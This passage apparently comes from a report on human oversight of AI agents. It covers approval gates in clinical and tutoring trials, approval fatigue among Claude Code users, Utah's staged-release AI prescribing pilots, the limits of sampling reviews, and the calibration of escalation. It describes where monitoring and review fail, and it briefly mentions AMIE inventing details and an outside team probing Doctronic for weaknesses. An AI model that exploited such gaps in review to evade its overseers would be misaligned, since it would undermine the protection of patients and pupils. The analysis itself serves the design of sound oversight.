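AMIE kept to the ban about as well as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, giving no advice in 90 per cent of its consultations against 91.7 per cent of theirs. The figure for early-career physicians was 71.7 per cent, perhaps because their training ties taking a history to explaining what is wrong. Raters found no definite breach in any of AMIE's consultations. However, it is not always clear what counts as advice. When three raters labelled 100 conversations from an earlier AMIE study turn by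 turn, their agreement was only 80 per cent. In one of the new cases, AMIE asked a patient for a more detailed log of blood pressure readings and added "but for now, that's fine", which the patient could easily take as reassurance about the readings.

The reviewing physicians released AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases (93.3 per cent). The panel rated the combined work of AMIE and its reviewer as good in 68.3 per cent of cases, against 43.3 per cent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 35 per cent for the early-career physicians. Reviewing a case took a physician about 40 per cent less time than a full consultation by text, but the consultation times come from an earlier study, and neither study measured ordinary visits in which doctor and patient talk.

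The reviewers' edits improved the diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 AMIE cases and made it worse in 13. The panel judged that reviewers had failed to edit the message to the patient appropriately in 43.3 per cent of cases. The edits generally helped the notes of the human clinicians, whose first drafts left more room for improvement. Vedadi and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the reviewers had no training for the task and that they and the panel may have had different readers of the note in mind. The reviewers did consistently correct details that AMIE had invented, and their edits tended to improve the advice on follow-up.

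The approval step kept a licensed physician responsible for every piece of advice, but it did not reliably improve the advice. A hospital could still want the step for accountability alone. It could not assume that a physician's approval improves a draft that is already good. AMIE's notes were also long and laborious to read. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and the researchers warn that actors and constructed cases do not represent a real clinic.

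### A tutor's gate: LearnLM in British schools

In the tutoring trial, a human tutor had to approve each of the AI's messages before it was sent. Google and Eedi, a mathematics platform that British secondary schools use in lessons, ran the trial for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. When a pupil answered the first question of a unit wrongly, the platform offered help. Pupils in one group received a hint written in advance for that mistake. Pupils in the other group entered a chat, and the platform decided at random whether a human tutor would write the messages alone or supervise LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching.

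LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. Its instructions were to use questions to lead the pupil to the mistake without revealing the answer. One of 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, then approved each draft as it was, or edited or rewrote it until they would have been happy to send it as their own. Pupils saw the same screen in both kinds of chat, but they knew from the consent process that tutors might use AI.

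LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The tutors sent 74.4 per cent exactly as written and 76.4 per cent with at most a character or two changed, typically by deleting an emoji. The median edit altered 59 characters.

Few of the edits concerned mathematics. Tutors changed the pace in 44.3 per cent of them, usually because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood or lost patience. One tutor described a child who had the right answer and just wanted to know, "Can I go now?" Another 19.5 per cent of the edits adjusted the tone. The tutors were mostly adding information about the pupil that LearnLM did not have, for instance that they had helped the same girl twice before.

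Reviewers found no harmful content and five factual errors, reported as 0.1 per cent of all drafts. That figure is probably too low, because the reviewers searched only the drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten and would have missed any wrong explanation that a tutor approved unchanged. The trial therefore gives good evidence of what tutors chose to correct but much weaker evidence of what they missed.

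| Share of pupils who answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat were clearly better than the written hint at helping pupils correct the immediate mistake. The result that attracted attention was on the next topic, where pupils who had LearnLM with a tutor did 5.5 percentage points better than pupils who had a tutor alone. The 95 per cent credible interval for that gap (the range that very probably contains the true value, given the data and the statistical model) runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The estimated probability that LearnLM with a tutor is better is 93.6 per cent, but a trial of this size can't rule out that there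 is no difference.

A school also can't tell from these results how LearnLM would perform on its own, because qualified teachers reviewed every message and changed about a quarter of them. Without those changes, frustrated pupils might have given up. Tutors also switched between the two kinds of chat on the same day, and some said they had picked up LearnLM's way of asking questions. If they used it in their own chats, the trial would understate LearnLM's advantage.

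The economic case for the arrangement depends on one tutor handling several chats at once. In a survey, 82.4 per cent of the tutors chose this as LearnLM's most useful feature. The trial's design did not allow researchers to measure it properly, and *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports only a later informal simulation, in which tutors with LearnLM kept up more conversations at once. Pupils are waiting for replies, so each additional chat leaves the tutor less time to read a draft before the pupil loses interest.

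### An engineer's gate: code for a controller

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged industrial computer that controls machinery. Many times a second, it reads the sensors, runs its program and switches motors, valves and heaters accordingly. A language model can write this program, and the natural place for an approval gate is just before someone loads the program into the controller. The illustrative example below returns to the bottling line.

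An engineer asks an agent for code that restarts the line after a jam.

1. The agent writes the code and passes it to a compiler, the software that translates it into instructions the controller can run. The compiler rejects a misspelt variable or a number in place of a yes-or-no value, and the agent tries again.
2. A simulator runs the code against a software model of the line. Bottles jam, the sensor clears and the simulated motor restarts. The agent can repeat this as often as it likes, because nothing real moves.
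3. The engineer compares the new code with the version now running, reads the test results and decides whether to load it.
4. Technicians load the program while the line is stationary and keep a copy of the old one.

Suppose the code compiles and passes every test, but restarts the motor as soon as the guard door closes. A technician could still be reaching into the machine from the other side. The compiler accepts the code because it is valid, and the simulation doesn't show the danger because it models only the bottles. An engineer who knows the line would insist that someone press a reset button before the motor restarts.

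The automatic checks spare the engineer from looking for spelling mistakes, but many passed tests can make the code look safer than it is. The engineer should therefore see which situations the tests left out. The approval should apply to one exact version of the program, so that any later change by the agent sends the code back through all three checks. Approval has to come before loading, not after a trial shift, because technicians can reload the old program within minutes but cannot undo an injury.

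### What people do after hundreds of approvals

The AMIE and LearnLM studies were short, and their reviewers knew that researchers were watching. The best large body of data on habits that form over months comes from programmers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval.

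According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved everything automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen above 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.

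Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, not a loss of supervision. Beginners check each step beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The interpretation is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that people are catching dangerous actions. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also have differed from the start. The data cover people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the following February used the tool very heavily.

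A second set of figures covers customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. Humans were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. A hospital that copied this pattern would approve the smallest share of actions in its longest workflows, where an early mistake can affect the most later steps.

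Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users who keep the manual prompts accept 93 per cent of them. It warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone does not show how common this is, because a careful reviewer would also accept 93 per cent if that share of the proposals were sound. The same doubt applies to the 56 messages that physicians released in the AMIE study, and only tests that include known errors can resolve it.

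Programmers who tire of approval prompts can turn them off, and the software records that they did. If a hospital makes approval compulsory, a tired physician can only approve cases faster, by reviewing each one less carefully. The log still shows a human approval for every case, so the hospital may believe that it has more oversight than the software firm when it has less.

Anthropic also found that 0.8 per cent of nearly a million sampled actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This suggests that requiring approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt people far less often than requiring it for every action. The figure does not carry over to a clinic or a school, because almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. A tutoring agent mainly sends messages, which cannot be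 undone once a pupil has read them. The figure also relies on Claude's classifications of the actions, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand.

### What review costs in time

A clinic can estimate how much time review will take before it buys an agent. If the agent drafts 200 messages a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, the review takes 100 minutes, which one person can fit into a working day.

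Now suppose the agent handles whole cases, and each of the 200 cases involves ten actions, such as looking up the record, checking the last blood test, drafting the renewal, sending it and notifying the patient. If every action needs approval, the reviewer has 2,000 decisions to make. At the same speed, they take 1,000 minutes, or 16 hours and 40 minutes, which is more than two full shifts.

| Arrangement for 200 cases a day | Decisions | Time for each | Total |
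|---|---|---|---|
| One draft per case | 200 | 30 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Ten actions per case, each with its own approval | 2,000 | 30 seconds | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Ten actions per case, approved together as a plan | 200 | 2 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Ten actions per case, approval only for the one that cannot be undone | 200 | 30 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes |

If the clinic requires all 2,000 approvals but allows only 100 minutes, the reviewer has three seconds for each, enough to click a button and perhaps read a patient's name. The clinic would have ten times as many approvals on file as with one draft per case, but the review would almost certainly be worse.

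Approving each case as a plan helps less than it seems to, because the two minutes in the table are an assumption, and a reviewer who has to understand how ten actions depend on each other may need longer. The last arrangement takes the least time, but 30 seconds may also be too short if the physician opens the record to check the nine earlier steps. The agent's summary can shorten this work only if it is accurate, and the physician is supposed to check that too.

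Even the 100 minutes for simple drafts is optimistic, because it assumes that the reviewer only reads. The LearnLM tutors changed 25.6 per cent of their drafts. At that rate a reviewer would edit about 51 of the 200 messages, and if each edit took another minute, the total would be about two and a half hours. Reviewing all the drafts in one sitting after lunch would also leave urgent cases from the morning waiting.

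Miura and colleagues call this work a "verification tax". They argue that fluent drafts add to it, because polished text looks finished and its omissions are harder to notice. They propose giving nurses protected time for the work and sending physicians only the cases that need them. If nurses spent 30 seconds on each of the 200 drafts and passed one in ten to a physician, who spent another 30 seconds on each, the physician's time would fall from 100 minutes to 10, but the clinic's total would rise to 110. This moves work from physicians to nurses, and the benefit disappears if the nurses have to read drafts on top of a full list of patients. A clinic that can't spare the time would do better to give the agent fewer cases than to check each one less carefully.

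## Review after the act and the gradual reduction of supervision

In a staged release, people reduce their review in steps as the agent meets set performance conditions. A clinic that cannot approve every case indefinitely can approve the early ones and check fewer later. Hospitals supervise junior doctors in a broadly similar way, and Utah has written staged release into its agreements with companies whose AI renews or writes prescriptions. The difficulty is that all the evidence for letting an agent act alone is gathered while people are still supervising it.

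### Doctronic's three phases

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, the renewal workflow stays the same in every phase, and only the physicians' review of the agent's decisions changes. Two checks can stop a request before the agent asks its medical questions. If the software can't match the patient's confirmed identity to the name on the photographed label, the patient gets an email address for technical support and no renewal. If Surescripts shows a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.

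The list of about 190 permitted drugs leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

In phase one, physicians review each decision for the first 250 patients before the renewal is issued. They judge whether the decision was appropriate, whether the agent took an accurate history, and how well it screened for interactions and reasoned about symptoms. In phase two, they ask the same questions about every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but after the renewal is issued. In phase three, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases every quarter and examine the whole system once a year.

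The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure at each phase, including how often the AI approves a request and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no thresholds. In April 2026 the state told the licensing board, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two can begin, but again gave no number. Officials must therefore judge whether Doctronic has met the requirement, and they can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy did set thresholds for another company, Legion Health, requiring more than 98 per cent agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent over the next 1,000.

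Two press accounts of the phases differ from the signed agreement. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The drug list has nine classes, so this would require up to 2,250 reviews before the AI worked alone in all of them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10 per cent of cases, which would mean about 100 reviews instead of the 1,000 the agreement requires. The office's director can amend the protocol in writing, so either account may reflect a later plan.

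Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* (2026) reported in July that doctors were reviewing every refill and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. By then, most of the agreement's twelve-month term, which began in October 2025, had passed. Doctronic can ask for one extension of up to a year.

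### Nolla Health and first prescriptions

Nolla Health, a New York company, began a second kind of pilot on 5 October 2026. Its software writes first prescriptions, which Doctronic's may not do, but only for eight topical acne medicines. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history, and the software scores the acne, picks a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy (HealthDay, 2026). A physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are sent. For the next 400 patients, the physician reviews prescriptions weekly, after they are sent, and from then on checks at least 10 per cent once a month.

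Nolla's terms also require 95 per cent concordance and no missed hard stops. A hard stop is a finding that must prevent the software from prescribing at all. These two conditions make more sense than a single agreement rate. Two competent doctors may well choose different creams for the same face, so a few disagreements in 100 cases need not be a concern, but even one prescription for a patient who should never have had the drug is a different kind of failure.

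| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs | Writes first prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels |
| Review of every case before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Sample after that | 5 to 10 per cent, monthly | At least 10 per cent, monthly |
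| Condition for less review | Benchmarks without pass marks | 95 per cent concordance, no missed hard stops |
| Latest reported phase | Phase one, seven months after launch | First phase, from 5 October 2026 |

Nolla's software makes a bigger decision than Doctronic's and goes through fewer reviews before it acts alone. Having fewer reviews is defensible if the worst likely outcome is red or peeling skin, which is roughly the argument Nolla's chief executive makes. Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, and an overlooked problem with those can kill a patient.

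Utah has approved two more pilots, one from August AI for refills and one from Expect Fitness for pelvic floor therapy. HealthDay reports that both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. This requirement at least prevents a company from moving to the next phase merely because it has processed enough patients.

### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic programme only after it was live. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, attended the board's March 2026 meeting. Several members objected that the company was refilling prescriptions without seeing the patient, which they called practising medicine without a licence. Some also questioned particular drugs on the list. The chair, Alan Smith, said, "I'm just very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths" (KUER, *Utah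 dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026).

On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the programme at once. The state refused the next day. It replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch and had prompted changes, that a physician was approving every renewal, and that the office could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. In a footnote, the state also complained that the board should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting. The state did not say what the medical professionals had concluded overall, and KUER got no immediate answer when it asked.

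The state had the better argument about the immediate danger. The board did not mention in its letter that physicians were checking every renewal, and with those checks patients were probably no worse protected than those whose own clinics approve refills from a queue. But the pilot exists to find out whether physicians can stop checking every renewal, and the state said little in its reply about why success in phase one would justify that. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed that they were safe. It wrote that concordance alone could not establish this.

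In its May memorandum, the state made a fuller case that requiring a complete health record from Doctronic would hold it to a standard that several ordinary ways of getting a refill do not meet. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without a prescriber's consent. Doctors elsewhere who are covering for colleagues often approve refill requests without looking closely at recent tests. The office also cited an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. It conceded, however, that a pharmacist talks to the patient in person and may remember them, and that missing information does the most harm in long-term illness, which is all the pilot covers.

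The estimate of deaths measures the size of the problem, not how much of it an online renewal service would solve, since some people skip doses because of the price or the side effects. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Leaving them until later is prudent for safety, but officials may have to decide on phase two with little idea of what patients gain from the service.

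The board did change the programme, if not as much as it wanted. The May memorandum proposed several new rules:

- Flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, should come off the list, along with similar drugs.
- Before renewing any of three drugs that prevent blood clots, the agent should ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned operations. Any "yes" should send the case to a physician. The patient should also see a physician at about day 90, and a physician should review the case twice a year after that.
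- Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and see a physician at day 90.
- Doctronic should encourage patients to share their full health record or accept a free remote appointment, and should record the reason if they decline.

These rules make supervision depend on the drug as well as the phase, which is better than using a single count of patients. They also weaken one of the memorandum's reasons for recommending against a compulsory full record, which was that the list already excluded the drugs for which a record matters most. In the same document, the office asks for blood tests before some of the listed drugs are supplied.

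The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, prepared for the board, later listed changes to the pilot that included the removal of one drug, stronger record requirements and an outside check of Doctronic's data. HealthDay, however, reported that two drugs were removed. In June the board discussed a working group or a peer review committee with the AI office, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). One member, James Sutton, objected that the state had asked how to do this before asking whether it should. Boyd later told Fierce Healthcare that a joint working group existed. Nolla met with the board before being approved, and a physician chosen by the board now oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

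### From supervised to unsupervised performance

If Doctronic's AI completes phase one with a good record, officials who conclude that it will also do well alone have to assume that later cases will resemble the early ones, that the software will stay the same, that the reviewers could recognise an error and had no reason to overlook it, and that there were enough cases for rare errors to appear. Any of these assumptions could be false without the phase-one record revealing it.

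Later patients may differ from the first 250. In its memorandum, the state acknowledges an unknown bias in who chooses to use the service. Early users might be comfortable with technology and careful about their medicines, while a cheap service that works in minutes would attract people who have not seen a doctor for years. The drugs may change too. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add more, possibly including injectable diabetes drugs, once it has shown that the system is safe. A good record on blood pressure tablets would provide very little evidence about the system's safety with these new drugs.

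Even within the present list, the first 250 patients cover some drugs thinly. Five of the list's 192 original entries prevent clotting, and if patients were spread evenly across the list, only six or seven of the first 250 would take one of them. In practice some drugs are much more common than others, but officials would still need to look at the record class by class. Becker's Hospital Review reported a version with 250 prescriptions per class, which would be a better test on this point than the agreement's version.

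Some patients will also lie. An outside team that tried to trick Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities, although the state's AI office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent access to controlled substances. People who want to misuse a service have less reason to try while a doctor reads every request. Attempts may become more common once doctors stop doing so, and the cases they reviewed earlier would then understate the problem.

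The software is unlikely to stay the same either. The agreement provides for regular updates to the software's safety parameters and training based on clinical outcomes, but the three phases don't restart the count of reviewed patients after an update. Physicians judged some of the AI's early escalations overly cautious, and Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Patients may benefit, since needless escalation delays their medicine. But the review of 250 patients would then have tested a more cautious version than the one that later acts alone.

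Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, calls a related danger "scope creep". According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, she argues that vendors may be able to significantly change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic could partly address this concern by running each new version on the cases that physicians had already reviewed and sending them only the decisions that changed. That would catch many faults with little extra work for physicians, although old transcripts can't show how patients would answer the new version's questions.

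Another problem is the reviewers' independence. In the first five months, physicians initially agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals that the AI recommended, but they worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent review. Independence matters more when there is a pass mark for agreement, such as Nolla's or Legion's, because a reviewer whose employer needs 95 per cent agreement knows that agreeing helps the employer. Nolla's arrangement with the board is a reasonable protection, and it presumably costs the company little.

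Even independent reviewers can miss what the agent misses if they rely on the information it gathered, as these reviewers did. Suppose a patient asks to renew sertraline, an antidepressant, and does not mention that another doctor has recently diagnosed bipolar disorder. Antidepressants can trigger mania in people with that condition. Surescripts shows only that the patient has been collecting the tablets. The AI approves the renewal, the physician reads the same transcript and agrees, and the case counts as a success. A reviewer with the patient's full health record might have caught the problem, so a fair test would give some reviewers that record and hide the AI's decision from them.

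The state's slides report that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging if the aim is to match ordinary practice, but the agreement rate is a loose measure, since even a good doctor would not score 100 per cent. According to the state's status page, Doctronic's disagreements with its reviewers ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published scale. These risk ratings are more useful than the agreement rate, which counts a dispute about one more blood test the same as a dispute about a dangerous drug.

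A clean safety record from phase one also needs careful interpretation. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious incidents, but patients had been served by the AI and a physician together. If the AI approved a dangerous renewal and the physician stopped it, the patient came to no harm and no incident followed. Evidence of how the AI would perform alone therefore has to come from the decisions physicians corrected rather than from patient outcomes.

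### How much 250 clean cases can prove

Suppose that all of these assumptions hold and that physicians find no serious error in the first 250 cases. The true rate of serious error could still be higher than anyone would accept. If each case independently has a chance *p* of a serious error, the chance of seeing none in 250 cases is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 1.2 per cent. Statisticians therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 1.2 per cent. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

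After 1,250 clean cases, the number at the end of Doctronic's phase two, the upper limit falls to about 0.24 per cent. The last column of the table below assumes, for illustration, that reviewers notice only 70 per cent of serious errors.

| Cases with no serious error found | Upper limit on the true rate | Errors per 10,000 cases at that limit | Upper limit if reviewers catch 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
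| 100 (Nolla, first phase) | 3.0% | About 300 | 4.2% |
| 250 (Doctronic, phase one) | 1.2% | About 120 | 1.7% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two phases) | 0.6% | About 60 | 0.85% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, phases one and two) | 0.24% | About 24 | 0.34% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 | 0.14% |

These are limits, not estimates, and an AI that makes no serious errors would produce the same clean record. But officials who wanted to rule out a serious error rate above 1 in 1,000 would need about 3,000 clean cases, 12 times as many as phase one provides. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000.

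The real upper limits are probably higher. A case tests whether the AI approves something dangerous only if the AI approved the renewal, and it passed more than a quarter of early cases to a physician. That leaves about 180 approvals in every 250 cases, which raises the upper limit to nearly 1.7 per cent even if reviewers miss nothing. The cases are also not fully independent. Pavelle says many patients return for a second or third prescription almost immediately, and an error about one patient's kidneys could affect all three.

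Nolla's rule about hard stops has the same problem, but worse. If 10 of its first 100 patients have a condition that should block the prescription and the software catches all 10, Nolla has met the rule. But with only 10 cases, even a perfect result is consistent with the software missing up to about 26 per cent of such patients in the long run. Nolla could learn far more by testing the software, before it treats anyone, on several hundred invented patients, each with a reason not to prescribe. Invented patients are easier than real ones in some ways, but they can supply enough of the rare cases.

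Even so, 250 is a defensible number for a first step. A physician still reads every case in phase two, so a mistake in moving to that phase would probably come to light within 1,000 patients, and the physician might reach some of them before they had taken many tablets. The state promised that this review would happen "soon after" the prescription was issued. Moving to phase three is a larger step, because most cases then get no review. Judging that step fairly also requires an error rate for ordinary practice, because 0.2 per cent might be better or worse than the rate for a tired doctor with 80 refill requests in a queue. The state's memorandum cites evidence that such queues exist but notes that national data on how closely doctors review each request are limited.

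### What a monthly sample finds

In phase three, review finds a harmful renewal only if it is in the sample and the physician recognises it as harmful. Suppose 1 renewal in 1,000 is harmful, and physicians review a random 10 per cent of renewals and recognise 70 per cent of the harmful ones they read. Review would then find 7 per cent of harmful renewals (10 per cent of 70 per cent). On average, about 14 harmful renewals (1 divided by 0.07) would occur by the time review found one, and Doctronic would have issued about 14,000 renewals in total.

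| Share of renewals reviewed | Chance that review finds a given harmful one | Average number of harmful renewals by the first find | Renewals issued by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 1.4 | About 1,400 |
| 10 per cent | 7% | 14 | About 14,000 |
| 5 per cent | 3.5% | 29 | About 29,000 |

Fourteen is only an average. Review has an even chance of finding at least one of the first ten harmful renewals, but about a 1 in 20 chance of finding none of the first 41. The agreement lets Doctronic choose a review rate between 5 and 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, twice as many patients are harmed on average before anyone notices as at 10 per cent.

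A monthly sample is only slightly better at showing that the system has changed. Suppose an update raises the share of harmful renewals tenfold, to 1 in 100, in a service that issues 1,000 renewals a month. Ten patients a month would then receive a harmful renewal. Physicians review a sample of 100 cases, which would contain one harmful renewal on average, and they recognise harmful renewals 70 per cent of the time. They would have about a one in two chance of finding none in the first month. By the time they find one, a patient with a 30-day supply may have finished it.

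Doctronic could improve these odds without adding reviews. Most of the renewals in a random sample are for drugs that rarely hurt anyone. If most of the danger lay in a tenth of the renewals, say those for blood thinners and for patients with several long-term illnesses, physicians could review all of those and catch about 70 per cent of the harm there, for the same work as a 10 per cent random sample. They would still need a small random sample of the rest, because nobody knows in advance where every danger lies. The quarterly analysis of escalated cases cannot replace these reviews, because the agent has already handed those cases to a physician and the dangerous ones are those it approved with confidence.

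People can also find errors outside review. Pharmacists can refer a renewal to a physician, patients can complain to the state, and Doctronic must report any harm it hears about. These channels cover every renewal, not just the tenth that is reviewed, but they depend on someone noticing a problem. A patient with a sudden rash will probably call, but one who stays for a year on a dose that no longer controls their blood pressure may feel well and have no reason to call.

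### The essays that Massachusetts misscored

A scoring error in Massachusetts in 2025 shows that checking a sample can miss a problem even when the sample is large enough that it should probably catch it. The state uses AI to score essays in its standardised school tests. The software is trained on essays that people have scored, and people then give about 10 per cent of the machine-scored essays a second reading. That year about 1,400 essays received wrong scores, NBC10 Boston reported. In one case that the station traced, a third-grade teacher in Lowell was reading her pupils' essays over the summer, noticed that some of the scores made no sense and told her principal. The district alerted the state, and the testing contractor rescored the essays before the results became final.

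If the second readers had drawn their 10 per cent at random from essays that included the wrongly scored ones, they would have read about 140 of those. Even a careless reader should notice something in that many essays, so sample size can't have been the problem. The state blamed a temporary technical issue, which leaves several possible explanations. The second readings may have happened before the fault appeared, or may have missed the affected batch. Readers may also have noticed low scores one at a time and treated each as an ordinary difference of opinion, so nobody saw the pattern. A sample protects people only if someone collects the disagreements, looks for a common cause and has the authority to stop the scoring.

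Unlike the second readers, the teacher knew the children and what they could write, and she had both the essay and the score in front of her. She also made her discovery early enough to matter, because the state had sent preliminary results to districts with time to report mistakes. Schools that let an agent mark essays could easily do the same by showing teachers the essays and marks together before pupils receive their marks.

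It would be harder to copy in Utah. Patients can tell whether the tablets are the usual ones, but usually not whether a doctor with their full record would still prescribe them. Their regular doctor is best placed to tell but takes no part in the renewal, and the state's memorandum cites an estimate that about a fifth of Utah adults have no regular doctor. Doctronic could notify the patient's regular doctor, if there is one, of each renewal. Some doctors would ignore the notice, as they ignore many of their messages, but the others would check the renewal against information that neither the AI nor its reviewer had seen.

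## Escalation: when the agent hands a case to a person

Escalation is the transfer of a case from the agent to a person because the case meets a set condition. It is meant to catch mistakes before they take effect, whereas random sampling finds them afterwards and partly by luck. Escalation takes less staff time than an approval gate because people see only the cases the software sends them, but no one sees the rest. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) lists unclear escalation rules among the gaps in oversight of clinical agents that carry out several steps with little human review.

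### What sets off an escalation

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule in ordinary code. The questions Utah proposed for patients on blood thinners work this way. A school could escalate any message that mentions self-harm, and a factory could escalate any bearing temperature above 80 degrees. Staff can test such a rule before anyone relies on it, but it covers only dangers that someone anticipated.

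Conflicting data can also trigger an escalation, as when the pharmacy record and the pill bottle give different doses. If two sensors on one bearing differ by 30 degrees, the agent can call a technician without working out which is faulty. This trigger doesn't work when the agent has only one source, such as a patient who leaves out a new diagnosis.

A third trigger is the model's uncertainty. Medical Economics reports that Doctronic has programmed its AI to defer to a clinician when it detects something unusual or is uncertain. This can cover cases that no one wrote a rule for, provided the software can detect when a case is beyond its abilities.

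The last kind is a request from a person. In Utah, a patient can ask for a physician, or a pharmacist can refer a renewal to one. A pupil might press a help button, and an operator might take over the line. Such a request doesn't depend on the agent noticing its own error, so it should be easy to make and hard for the agent to block. A button handled by the surrounding software is safer than a typed request that the model has to interpret. Still, people ask for help only when they suspect a problem, so a pupil who believes a wrong hint has no reason to ask.

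Once an escalation is triggered, a person has to take up the case. When Doctronic's AI finds a prescription ineligible, the patient can get a code for a free video consultation with a doctor, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). A patient who doesn't use the code may run out of tablets, even though the log records a successful escalation.

Designers need to choose a default action for when nobody responds to a case the agent has escalated. A bottling line can slow down, and a tutoring program can withhold a hint. Prescriptions have no safe default, but Utah already allows pharmacists to dispense an emergency supply, which partly fills this gap.

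### Why confidence must be calibrated

A language model can write "I am 98 per cent sure", but it produces that number the same way it produces any other text. The number is useful for triggering escalation only if it is calibrated, meaning that the model is right in about 98 per cent of the cases where it outputs that figure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent reports 98 per cent confidence in each of 1,000 renewals, and the clinic escalates anything below 95 per cent. If the agent is calibrated, about 20 of the renewals are wrong. If it is right only 92 per cent of the time, about 80 are wrong, four times as many as the clinic expected, and none of them reaches a physician because the reported confidence is always above the threshold.

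To check calibration, the clinic groups past decisions by stated confidence and compares each group with what independent physicians decided. If decisions marked 98 per cent are right 92 per cent of the time, the software can then treat 98 as 92. The check takes a lot of cases, because each group needs enough errors to give a reliable rate. The clinic also has to repeat it after an update or when new drugs are added to the list.

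Calibration alone isn't enough to decide which cases an agent should hand to a person. An agent that is right in 91 per cent of its cases can report 91 per cent confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated, but that score is useless for escalation because it is the same for right and wrong decisions. The confidence also has to be lower on the cases the agent gets wrong. Running the same case several times and counting how often the decision changes can help, but a model that lacks a crucial fact may reach the same wrong decision every time.

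### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong decision takes effect, *d* the chance that a reviewer corrects the error, and *c* the cost of the review plus any harm from the delay.

If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it escalates, the clinic pays *c* every time, and an error still gets through with chance 1 − *d*. The expected cost is then *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

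*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* < *p* × *L*

which simplifies to

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The loss the reviewer can be expected to prevent must exceed the cost of asking. The numbers in this table are invented.

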